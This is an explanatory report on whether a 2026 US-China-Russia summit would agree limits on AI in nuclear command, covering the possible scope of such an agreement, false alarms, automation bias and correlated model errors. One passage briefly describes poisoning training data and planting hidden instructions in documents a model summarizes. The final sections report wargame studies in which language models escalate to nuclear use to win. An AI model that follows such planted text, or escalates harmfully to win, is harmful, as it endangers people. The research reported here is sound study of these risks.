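On the day of the newspaper report, Rubio spoke by phone with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. Each government then published a readout, or official account, of the call. Xinhua's *Chinese FM holds positive, constructive phone talks with Rubio on China-U.S. ties* (2026) gives the Chinese readout. The State Department posted the American readout on X, and the table uses the passages of it that Reuters reported.

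| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the call | No description | "Positive and constructive" |
| Visits | Trump's trip to Shenzhen and Xi's to Florida for the G20 summit in December | Xi's September visit to the United States went well; each side should support the other's summit |
| The relationship | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability," based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | A "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" |
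| Disputes | Nothing | The two sides should properly handle "differences and sensitive issues" |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders' conversations should advance "goals such as peace and denuclearization" | Nothing |
| Meeting with Russia | Such conversations could take place at "any potential trilateral leaders meeting" | Nothing |
| AI | Nothing | Nothing |

The Chinese account of the call does not mention AI, and neither do the passages of the American post that Reuters and Global Times quoted. The two foreign ministers were discussing their leaders' meetings, and they spoke on the same day that unnamed people described AI as the most promising subject for the three leaders.

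The only substantial phrase the two accounts share is "strategic stability." Nuclear specialists use it to mean a situation in which no power has reason to strike first, but here both governments were using it to describe their entire relationship, including trade and Taiwan. Their leaders had adopted it as a slogan earlier in the year, so its appearance in both accounts does not show that the two governments had agreed on anything nuclear.

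Only the American account includes the carefully worded sentence on denuclearization. In it, Rubio and Wang "agreed on the importance" of conversations between leaders, for goals "such as" denuclearization, at a "potential" meeting. Wang could have accepted that wording without agreeing to discuss China's warheads. He may also have said something noncommittal that Rubio's staff reported as agreement.

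The Chinese account does not mention nuclear weapons, Russia or AI. It came out before the American text, so the omission was not a response to it. Xinhua's English version is timestamped 00:16 Beijing time on 12 November, and more than two and a half hours later The Straits Times was still reporting that the State Department had published nothing. The omission did not arise in translation either, because the Chinese original, reprinted by the Communist Party site Dangjian, also leaves out all three subjects.

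Zhang Jiadong of Fudan University told Global Times that China, as host, wanted to create good conditions for the leaders to talk, while the United States wanted to use the gathering for its own priorities. Yang Xiyu of the China Institute of International Studies, which is close to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said Washington might hope to contain the risks in its relations with Russia and the conflict in Ukraine. Yang's comment came one day after the sources had said Ukraine was mostly set aside.

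### The last week

The leaders' attendance was certain before the agenda was. The White House had confirmed the meeting by 14 November, and Beijing also confirmed it but did not mention arms control.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Russia's Foreign Ministry said that the three sides would settle the agenda at the last moment. The US was still changing its stated goal that day. The Financial Times reported that the leaders were going into the meeting without an agreed agenda.

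Leaving the agenda open so late let Trump tell his public that he was going to Shenzhen to discuss denuclearization, while Xi avoided agreeing to do so. A fixed list of subjects would have forced one of them to back down before the meeting, so the open agenda was not necessarily a sign that the preparations had failed. But it also made subjects easy to drop, since no government had publicly committed to raising them.

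The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), published on the eve of the meeting, argued that it would be significant if the leaders committed to expert dialogues and gave clear orders to start them. This modest goal did not require agreement on any particular weapon or technology. Hui Zhang's *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, was more ambitious and called the meeting a possible starting point for a three-way arms control agreement.

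### Telling an agreed item from a floated one

An agenda item is floated when one government suggests it or one official mentions it to a reporter. It is agreed when all the governments accept that their leaders will take it up, even if they have no text to sign. News reports often blur these stages, but the verbs usually show which one is meant. The South China Morning Post's sources said that working groups "discussed" AI and that a commitment "might" result. If the item had been agreed, officials could normally have said more, such as that the leaders would announce it or that a draft existed.

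Comparing official accounts also helps. A phrase that both governments had accepted appears in both accounts of Rubio's call, while a subject that mainly one of them wanted appears in only one. A subject missing from both is harder to interpret, because governments sometimes keep quiet about a finished agreement so that their leaders can announce it. Neither account mentions AI, which could mean that officials had made little progress or that they had nearly finished and were saving the news for Shenzhen.

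The Russian statement of 16 November is stronger evidence because it came from a participant, on the record and close to the meeting. If the agenda was still open then, AI did not yet have a settled place on it. The statement is not proof, however, because officials can draft a declaration while others are still arguing about the order of subjects, and the three leaders issued a joint text three days later.

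An agreement on AI in nuclear command still needed Russia's consent. The United States and China had already endorsed the principle of human control, so their silence in November mattered less. A single sentence of support from Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov or the Russian Foreign Ministry would have been more informative than more articles based on the original report.

The South China Morning Post had published a similar report in November 2023. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. That report was more definite than the 2026 one because it described a landmark agreement that the two presidents were about to announce. It raised hopes of a joint statement for several days, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety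 talks with China* (2023), but the presidents agreed only to hold talks on AI risk and safety.

One failed forecast is not enough to dismiss the newspaper's sources, who were right about what officials were discussing but wrong about how close they were to finishing. The White House wanted to discuss AI in nuclear command with China, as the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense before that summit. A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

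## Which uses of AI an agreement would cover

Governments must choose which systems an AI agreement would cover before they can word it. The Lima statement applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post's report used two wider phrases, "nuclear command and control" and "critical weapon systems," which cover different systems. The second could include a robotic torpedo but exclude a warning computer. None of the three governments has published a draft that would show which they meant.

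US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI to play a larger part across this system over the next decade.

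Some of these uses are trivial. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives the uncontroversial example of a word processor that completes a typist's words in a report on missiles. At the other extreme, Lin calls the use of AI in the order to launch "absurd on the face of it." For uses between these extremes, Lin suggests six tests. A use is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies already do something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against a known truth, if the rest of the system works without it, and if someone can stop the worst results of a failure.

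### The candidate uses

In early warning, software separates missile launches from everything else that satellites and radars pick up. Northrop Grumman, a US defense company, was developing such a program for the Space Force in 2024, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. If these programs work, crews will investigate fewer false alarms and the president may have more time to decide.

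Detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, and Agahi doubts that software has the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test flights and simulations. The usual proposal is to limit AI in warning systems by requiring a person to interpret each alert before it goes further. Hardly anyone proposes a ban, since these systems are already partly automated.

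Fusion means combining many sources into one picture. In September 2026, the Pentagon advertised the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a project for software that merges live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports. The software must display new data within five seconds of its arrival, and ideally within two. No team of analysts could read that much material so quickly, which is the main argument for automating the work.

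The main argument against using AI to fuse sensor data is that the combined picture can look clear even when some of the data behind it is wrong. Shanahan warns of "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. Fusion could also weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. If satellite and radar data both pass through one model, a fault in that model can corrupt both. Proposals again tend to favor limits. Shanahan, for example, would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

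Decision support for leaders is riskier by Lin's tests. A model might summarize the attack for the president, compare possible responses and predict the enemy's next move. Because the briefing is so short, a faster and clearer comparison would be valuable. But mistakes could be catastrophic, nobody can check a prediction about an enemy's intentions at the time, and the president has only minutes to review anything. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a president still could not check how a model reached its advice in the time available. Most proposals would limit this use, but few would ban it.

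The risk of using AI in strike planning depends on how much time people have to check its output. In peacetime, planners can use software to find the best flight path for a cruise missile and then spend months checking the result. In a crisis, they would have to accept or reject new targets almost at once. The US military already wants software that suggests targets quickly in conventional war. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project and continuing concerns about how to govern software agents. For nuclear forces, writers usually accept the use of AI in peacetime planning without a special rule but want limits on its use to select targets in real time.

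Targeting also includes finding the other side's weapons. AI that combines data from many sensors might locate missile submarines at sea or mobile launchers on land, which are valuable because they are hard to find. A government that feared losing them might strike first in a crisis or build more warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* points out. Lin thinks governments are very unlikely to agree to give up such AI tools, because none could be sure the others had done so.

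Using AI for maintenance raises the fewest objections. Software can predict when a part will fail so that crews can replace it just beforehand, as airlines and factories do. AI could also help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons by flagging signs of trouble for a human to review. People rarely propose rules for either use.

Communications need more care than the other uses of AI they are often grouped with as harmless. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command network. Such a program could catch an intruder faster than a human would, but it could also mistake unusual traffic for an attack and cut off a link during a crisis, when traffic is likely to be unusual. A blocked link could stop a warning or an order, which is more serious than wasting a spare part because of a bad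 forecast. A reasonable limit would let crews override the program and keep a second link that it does not control.

Carrying out a launch order is a separate step from deciding on one. Software could do the work of the war room and the launch crews, and a government that fears losing its leaders or crews in a first strike might want it to. Automated launch systems might also make nuclear threats more credible or effective, and *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) found some evidence of this, even among policymakers. The likely reason is that an opponent may expect a president, but not a machine, to back down.

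The human launch chain exists partly to prevent a launch that nobody has properly authorized. A crew might question a strange order, like the practice order that Strategic Command once sent as a real one, while a program would check only whether the codes were valid. Proposals for a ban most often cover automated launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends avoiding AI in automated retaliatory launch.

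The last use is in autonomous delivery vehicles. Ballistic missiles already fly without a pilot, but people choose their targets before launch. An autonomous vehicle could choose its own route, avoid obstacles, wait near its target for a long time or identify the target itself. It would need no crew and could go around missile defenses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky because such systems have trouble identifying objects, navigating without satellite signals and resisting cyberattacks. Software has improved since that assessment, but a vehicle deep underwater is still hard to contact, so its owner may be unable to call it back. Critics usually want to ban this use too.

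### What the three governments have disclosed

The United States has said the most about how it would use AI in its nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Later that year Vice Admiral Richard Correll, nominated to replace him, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*) that it was "mission critical" to add "non-traditional" sensors to the missile warning system, so that it could draw on real-time data from more sources. More sensors produce more data, which strengthens the case for combining it automatically.

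Outside experts describe slower progress. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses in ordinary planning, intelligence and office work. Shanahan went further in 2025, writing that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's promise to accelerate decision-making, which Shanahan quotes in the same article. Shanahan may have meant only the last steps before a launch. The public record supports a narrower conclusion, that the United States wants AI to help its nuclear staff and has announced no plan to let it make decisions.

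China has said much less officially. In its 2019 defense white paper, the government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon," but it has not said what AI does in its nuclear command system. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing for a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike," in which China would launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The satellites and radars that the Pentagon describes would suit that purpose. A force with only minutes to react would also have good reason to automate the sorting of signals, but whether China does so is a guess.

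There is more public material on Chinese military decision-making, but it concerns conventional war. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in 2025 that a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Their account of their own project shows interest in fast decision support, but it does not show that Chinese commanders use such systems, let alone that Xi would see their output in a nuclear crisis.

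Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, and has said very little about it. The Soviet Union put this "dead hand" system into service in the 1980s. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Software would then check whether the system had lost contact with them and whether its sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both had happened, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers would still have to fire the command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

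The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the system by its nickname, "Dead Hand", in an online quarrel with Trump. His threat gave no technical information. Russia has not disclosed whether it has since replaced the bunker officers or added machine learning. The original design relied on those officers and worked without machine learning, so Moscow could argue that a promise about "AI" does not apply to it.

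Poseidon, a newer system, is a large torpedo with its own nuclear reactor, which Russia says can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin unveiled it in 2018. In October 2025 he announced a test in which it ran on its reactor after leaving a submarine, and said that nothing could intercept it. Its range implies that it must navigate alone for long periods, but Russia has not explained how it does so. Outsiders have inferred how autonomously it could operate and whether a crew could recall it. Russia has never said that Poseidon chooses its own targets.

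### Shared satellites, shared software

An agreement about "nuclear" AI would have to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones, but the armed forces are joining the two. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking all its forces in one network has three stages, called "sense," "make sense" and "act." AI is used mostly in the second, to organize incoming information for commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into the same network.

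Missile warning already serves both nuclear and conventional missions. US infrared satellites can detect a short-range missile in a regional war as well as an intercontinental one. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Strategic Command is still responsible for the integrity of the attack warning system, but Space Command runs the sensors, the missile warning center and the system that combines their data. An inspector who looked only at Strategic Command, the nuclear command, would therefore miss the place where the warning data are combined.

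The Defense Innovation Unit's project illustrates the problem. An alert that the enemy has launched a missile matters to nuclear commanders as well as to missile defense, but the project's description refers to "space and missile threats" and never mentions nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) also presents the project as a missile defense story. The Pentagon wants the alerts to work whether an analyst handles each one, a person only supervises, or the workflow is fully automated.

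Some weapons, such as China's DF-26 missile, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the same software could plan both kinds of strike. Correll told the Senate that Strategic Command was integrating nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities in its plans. A model that drafted options from those plans could list a conventional strike beside a nuclear one.

Indirect connections are the hardest to trace. An analyst might ask a chatbot to summarize reports on submarine movements for a regional headquarters, which then puts the summary in its own assessment. The nuclear staff might later use that assessment without knowing that a chatbot contributed to it. Shanahan considers this risk more immediate than most people assume, because the software never has to enter the nuclear command system.

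AI can also affect a nuclear decision without supplying information to the people who make it. Lin imagines a program with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If it attacked satellites that also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was beginning. A rule about nuclear command would not cover the program, since it belongs to a conventional force and attacks a target in space.

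### Three possible scopes

The narrowest agreement would cover only AI used in the decision to launch. A broader one would cover all AI that informs that decision, and the broadest would cover all AI that affects nuclear forces, including AI in conventional systems that send them information or threaten them. The table shows which of the uses above each agreement would cover.

| Use | Launch decision only | Everything that informs it | All AI near nuclear forces |
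|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fusing intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision support for leaders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Targeting and strike planning | No | If it shapes the leader's options | Yes |
| Communications and maintenance | No | Only links that carry warnings or advice | Yes |
| Carrying out a launch order | Only if software also decides | No, unless the text adds it | Yes |
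| Autonomous delivery vehicles | Not after a person orders the launch | No | Yes |

Suppose a warning center receives 200 signals in a tense week. A model scores each one and shows the crew the ten highest. The narrowest scope would not restrict this model, even if its scores led the crew to report high confidence in an attack and call the president.

The middle scope would cover a model that shows the crew only ten of 200 alerts, but negotiators would still have to say what the crew must do. If a rule required a person to assess every alert before passing it on, the crew could comply by reviewing the ten on the screen, and nobody would look at the other 190, which might include a real attack. A better rule would let the crew see all 200 and keep one type of sensor outside the model, so that the second confirmation stayed independent. The widest scope would cover both the model and the program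 that schedules radar repairs.

An agreement with the narrowest scope would allow a model to draft three options for the president's briefing, since the president could reject all three. But a president in a hurry may not think of an option the model left out, such as waiting for the radar data. Lin describes an extreme case in which no human is involved between the first sensor reading and the final recommendation, so the leader knows only what the software has provided.

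The middle scope handles this case better than the first. Few people prepare the briefing, and they draw on plans that already exist, so a rule could require an officer to write the options or check each one against the plans. The chatbot summaries produced earlier in the process, and software that helped write the plans years before, would be harder to cover. The widest scope would include both, but its rules would also apply to ordinary office software across the armed forces.

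Supporters of a narrow agreement can argue that it is the only kind three rivals could conclude quickly. It would also have some value, because a government may someday be tempted to build automated launch if it makes threats more credible, and a promise not to would make that more embarrassing. Still, Lin knows of no serious proposal to give a computer the launch decision, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do so. An agreement limited to that decision would mostly forbid something nobody plans to do. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* argued in 2024 that existing initiatives did not adequately address decision support or autonomous weapons.

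An agreement with the widest scope would treat AI used for maintenance the same as AI used for launch, and it would require each government to discuss conventional systems that it has strong reasons to keep secret. Governments would probably refuse, or accept a text so vague that it restricted nothing.

The middle scope is therefore the best of the three, with two changes. It should also cover carrying out a launch order, because otherwise a government could replace its launch crews with software and still comply. And it should define systems by where their output goes, not by whether their owner calls them nuclear. A missile defense program would then be covered if its alerts reached the people who brief the president.

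An agreement could cover a use of AI without banning it. Banning software that spots faulty sensors would do harm, because such software could prevent a war. Governments could ban automated launch, limit decision support and only report on warning software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* favors regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and the precautions they take.

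The choice of scope would affect the three governments unequally. The middle scope would affect American plans for fusing warning data and a Chinese warning system that is still growing. If it included execution, it would also force Russia to discuss Perimeter. Under the narrowest scope, Russia could keep Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, because officers in the bunker would still make the final choice. It could also keep Poseidon as long as a person ordered the launch.

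## What can go wrong when AI informs a nuclear decision

A president can make the launch decision personally and still base it on false information. AI could present a false alarm as a near-certain attack, repeat another system's error, or pass an enemy's deception into the briefing as fact. Officers could trust it too much, and leaders could have less time to think. There is no public evidence that AI has ever caused a nuclear alert, so the concern is based on older false alarms, experiments with people and simulated crises between language models.

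### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, reported an imminent nuclear attack on the United States. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and an airborne command post known as the "doomsday plane" took off (Kimball 2019). After six minutes, satellites had detected no missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a working NORAD computer.

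The tape simulated a large Soviet attack, so crews could not have found the mistake by studying their screens more closely. They needed data that had not passed through the same computer. The satellites and radars provided it and showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another warning. Missile crews again received preliminary launch warnings, and bomber crews boarded their planes. This time the number of missiles on the screens kept changing, which made officers suspicious. Three days later the computers produced almost the same data, and some bomber crews started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, reports that officers contained the problem without calling the conference that assesses missile threats.

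That year, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Jimmy Carter that the automated parts of the system might sometimes give misleading signs of an attack. He added that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data, according to the declassified memo that Time described.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning center near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about half sure. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that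 the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

People identified each false alarm in a different way. In 1979 officers checked the warning against sensors that the fault had not affected. In 1980 they noticed that the numbers made no sense, and in 1983 Petrov compared the warning with how he expected a war to start.

These cases cannot show how reliably people catch false alarms, because a serious failure might have left nobody to study it. They are also weak evidence about modern AI. Software that merges many sources could hide fluctuating numbers like those that revealed the chip fault. Petrov was judging a new system with known problems, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years might have decided differently. Even in 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, saw "a complacency" in how officials handled false alerts.

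### What one alarm is worth

A warning system can detect nearly every attack and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

Over 10 million days, or about 27,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

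| Warning system | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 98 | 10 | About 91% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 10% of them | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |
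| Two sensors that always err together | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |

Whether the two sensors fail independently matters more than how good either one is. If a second sensor of the same quality confirms an alarm, the chance that the alarm is real rises from 1 to 91 percent, but only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If the second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, most of the benefit disappears.

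The calculation also shows how a false alarm can reach the president as a confident warning. Suppose a satellite picks up reflected sunlight and a program reports a 99 percent match with a missile's exhaust. The figure measures how closely the flash resembles a launch, but the crew may read it as the chance that a launch has occurred. They report high confidence, and the officers preparing the briefing repeat their words. By minute nine, the president hears that the military is highly confident of an attack, when the chance may be 1 percent. A language model used to shorten the report might also drop the one sentence about the sensor's false alarms.

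The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the original sensor would be real about half the time. People are therefore right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. But doing so also makes false alarms more dangerous, and nobody can measure the real daily chance of a nuclear attack.

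### When systems make the same mistake

Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a radar, so radar can reveal the satellite's false alarm. Running both kinds of data through one program would remove this check, and even using separate programs may not preserve it. If a company trains one program on satellite data and another on radar data from the same simulated attacks, both may misread the same unusual event.

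The best evidence that AI models share errors comes from language models answering ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A military that chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail in the same cases.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one was right.

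*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates. If their errors had been independent, averaging all 15 estimates would have cut the error almost fourfold, but on two of the question sets it hardly fell. Contrary to the 2025 result, models from the same family did not share noticeably more errors than unrelated models. So two systems might not be independent even if they come from different developers.

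None of these tests involved missile warning. A program that classifies infrared flashes works differently from a chatbot answering legal questions, and its errors may overlap less with those of other systems. But the warning staff would need to measure how often their systems fail together, because they could not infer it from each system's accuracy.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

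Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The paper's case studies include incidents in US air defense. In 2003, for example, crews of the Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American jet that the system had classified as missiles.

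A person who relies too much on a warning system can act on a wrong alert or miss a danger because no alert appeared. In nuclear warning, the first error could start a war by accident, and the second could leave a real attack undetected. More reliable software may make these errors more common. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more of them with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An officer whose system had raised one false alarm in ten years would have had little practice in doubting it.

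The most relevant military experiment is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds at a time, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human analyst, and could change the answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from a survey of the public in nine countries.

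In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimated the rate at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often if the source was described as extensively tested.

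Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, a tendency Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many cases in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. They count 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. The figures for wrong advice are more useful, although they too may include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

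Training is a plausible reason why the cadets did better, but the study cannot prove it, because the public took the survey three years earlier, in 2022, and the cadets knew more about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the original study of 9,000 adults, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with a lot. This supports training but suggests that short courses may not be enough.

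Neither experiment resembles a nuclear alert. A cadet who misidentified a drawing of an aircraft lost nothing and could check the answer against a guide. A president would see a few sentences about missiles thousands of miles away, with no way to check them. The pressure of an alert might make a president more careful or more dependent on the briefing, and these results do not show which is more likely.

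People can also trust AI too little while checking it too little, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. Telling officers to be more skeptical of AI would therefore not necessarily improve their decisions, and they also need to know when it is reliable.

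### Deception and lost time

An adversary could interfere with an AI system before or during a crisis. It could add misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns to ignore a certain kind of launch. It could use decoys, or break into a network and insert false sensor readings similar to those the 1979 training tape produced by accident. If a language model summarizes intelligence, the adversary could plant forged reports or hide instructions in a document the model would read.

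A nuclear power would usually have little reason to fake an attack on a rival, because the rival might fire back. It would have more reason to hide a real launch, or to make the rival doubt its own warning system. A terrorist group or a third country might have more to gain from a false alarm. Adversaries could also deceive leaders without tampering with military computers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that AI-generated disinformation could interfere with the communication governments need to calm a crisis.

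AI could also leave leaders with less time to decide, even though speed is one of its main attractions. In a crisis, a government that sees its rival planning and targeting faster has reason to act sooner. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation in this way and overwhelm leaders with information. If a president has seven minutes to decide, receiving twice as many updates leaves half as much time to think about each one.

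If software cut two minutes from the preparation of the briefing, the president could use them to wait for radar data. But commanders could instead present the launch options two minutes earlier and expect an answer that much sooner, so the saved time helps only if the procedure reserves it for checking. In 1979 it took six minutes to establish that the satellites had detected no attack, which is nearly all the time Blair's schedule gives a president to decide.

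### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models recommend in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which five models, now several generations old, played the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

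Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) drew the most attention of any study that year. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

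At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme, to represent accidents, turned its choice into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

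GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A deadline meant that the game ended on a set turn, not that the model had only minutes to think. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The game's rules probably explain part of the aggression. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game, so a concession would usually have lost ground. Payne suggests that the models' training may discourage surrender, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they were trying to win a game that rewarded escalation. The study still shows that the models' training did not reliably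 stop them from using nuclear weapons to win.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a different design, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

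Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game had about 31 decisions. If each had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, almost half of all games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and models, and from each side in Payne's game responding to an aggressive opponent.

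Inconsistency is the more serious problem with using a language model as an adviser. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often for some countries than others, in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also had no human answers for comparison, and the fixed options left out sensible choices such as asking for more information.

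*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, and a launch always won the game. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With an added English instruction to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When it was told to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 percent. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in every language.

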